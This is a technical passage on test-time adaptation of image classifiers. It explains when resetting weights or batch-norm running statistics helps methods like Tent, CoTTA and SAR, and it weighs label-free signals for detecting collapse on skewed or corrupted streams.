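A reset can restore the original weights, the original running statistics or both. Methods that use batch statistics, such as Tent and CoTTA, have no running statistics to restore. SAR resets only the trainable parameters, which is enough for its group-norm and layer-norm networks because they keep no running statistics. RDumb's reset to the initial state would have to include the running statistics in any network that keeps them. In PyTorch, a model's complete saved state includes these statistics but its list of trainable parameters does not, so restoring only the trainable parameters leaves the statistics unchanged.

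Restoring only the weights or only the running statistics creates a mismatch. If only the weights are restored, the statistics at first describe features that the network no longer produces. If only the statistics are restored, they describe the original network's features, while the adapted weights produce different ones.

At each step, CoTTA gives each student weight a 0.1% chance of being reset to its source value, so after 1,000 steps about 37% of the weights have never been reset. Raising the chance to 10% improved accuracy on the long CIFAR10-C stream from 56.0% to 73.1%, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 52.8% to 29.0%.

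### How long a reset helps on a skewed stream

If the stream stays skewed, the effect of resetting the running statistics wears off at a speed set by the momentum. For the two-class channel in a stream that is 90% A throughout, with no change of domain, a reset moves the running mean from 0.8 back to the correct value of 0. Half of the error returns after seven batches at $m=0.1$, 69 at $m=0.01$ and 693 at $m=0.001$. Resetting every 1,000 batches therefore lowers the average error by about 1%, 10% and 63%, respectively.

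In fog, the reset also discards the correction for the fog, so it helps only in channels where class skew does more damage than the fog. With BN adapt, a reset has no effect because the method computes its statistics from the next batch, which is also skewed.

Resetting the weights helps only until further gradient steps degrade them again. On images with Gaussian noise, presented in class order, Tent's accuracy with the group-norm ResNet averaged 2.6%. If accuracy had stayed at the unadapted 17.9% and then collapsed suddenly to 0.1%, the collapse would have come after about 220 batches, given 100,000 images in batches of 64. A reset every 1,000 batches would then raise the average only to about 4%. Real collapses are more gradual, but the estimate shows why a reset interval that works for one method can be far too long for another.

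### Warning signs without labels

Resetting only when something has gone wrong would avoid needless losses, but it requires a signal that works without labels. One candidate is the distance between the statistics in use and the source statistics. Jiang and colleagues compute such a distance for each channel to decide which layers of FIND need grouping:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\sigma_T^2+(\mu_T-\mu_S)^2}{2\sigma_S^2}+\ln\frac{\sigma_S}{\sigma_T}-\frac12 ,$$

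where $T$ marks the test statistics and $S$ the source statistics. As an alarm, it would respond to every real change of domain. In the two-class channel, which has mean 0 and variance 2 in training, it gives these values:

| Test data | Mean | Variance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A, clear weather | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Both classes, fog that adds 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Both classes, fog that adds 1 and lowers contrast | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
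| Only B, fog that adds 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

A threshold of 0.3 would raise a false alarm in the third row, where the statistics are exactly right for the fog. It would also miss the last row, where the shift caused by the class hides the shift caused by the fog.

The skew of the predictions is just as ambiguous, since both a run of cars and fog can increase it. Comparing the adapted network's predictions with a frozen copy's on the same images would remove the effect of the run. But if adaptation is working, the two networks should disagree after a real shift. On ImageNet-C, BN adapt is 13.4 points more accurate than the unadapted network, so the two must label at least 13.4% of the images differently.

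Niu and colleagues propose redundancy and inequity as signs of collapse. They computed both from each batch as the group-norm ResNet adapted to images with Gaussian noise. In a run that later collapsed, inequity grew faster and faster early on, and redundancy rose sharply once the collapse was under way. Both stayed stable in a run that went well. However, both also increase with the severity of a corruption before any adaptation, so a sudden storm would look like the start of a collapse. Inequity also depends on the average feature of the batch, which is skewed toward cars when the batch contains only cars. Very low entropy, which triggers SAR's reset, is also an imperfect sign, since SAR's 0.9% on pixelation suggests that the reset was triggered too late or not at all.

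Testing the network on a fixed set of images avoids some of these false alarms, because the set's weather and class mix never change. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* does this with 150 images drawn evenly from the test domains. Every 50 batches, the researchers measured the effective rank of the network's features, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. The effective rank fell sharply, for example by half, in four of six collapses with batches of 64, and only slightly in the other two.

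A fixed set could also show whether a change in predictions comes from the weights or the statistics. If the set is normalized with its own batch statistics, only the weights can change the predictions. To isolate the statistics, the set can be passed through the original weights with the current running statistics. This second check would still show a change under real fog, because statistics adapted to fog are wrong for clear images.
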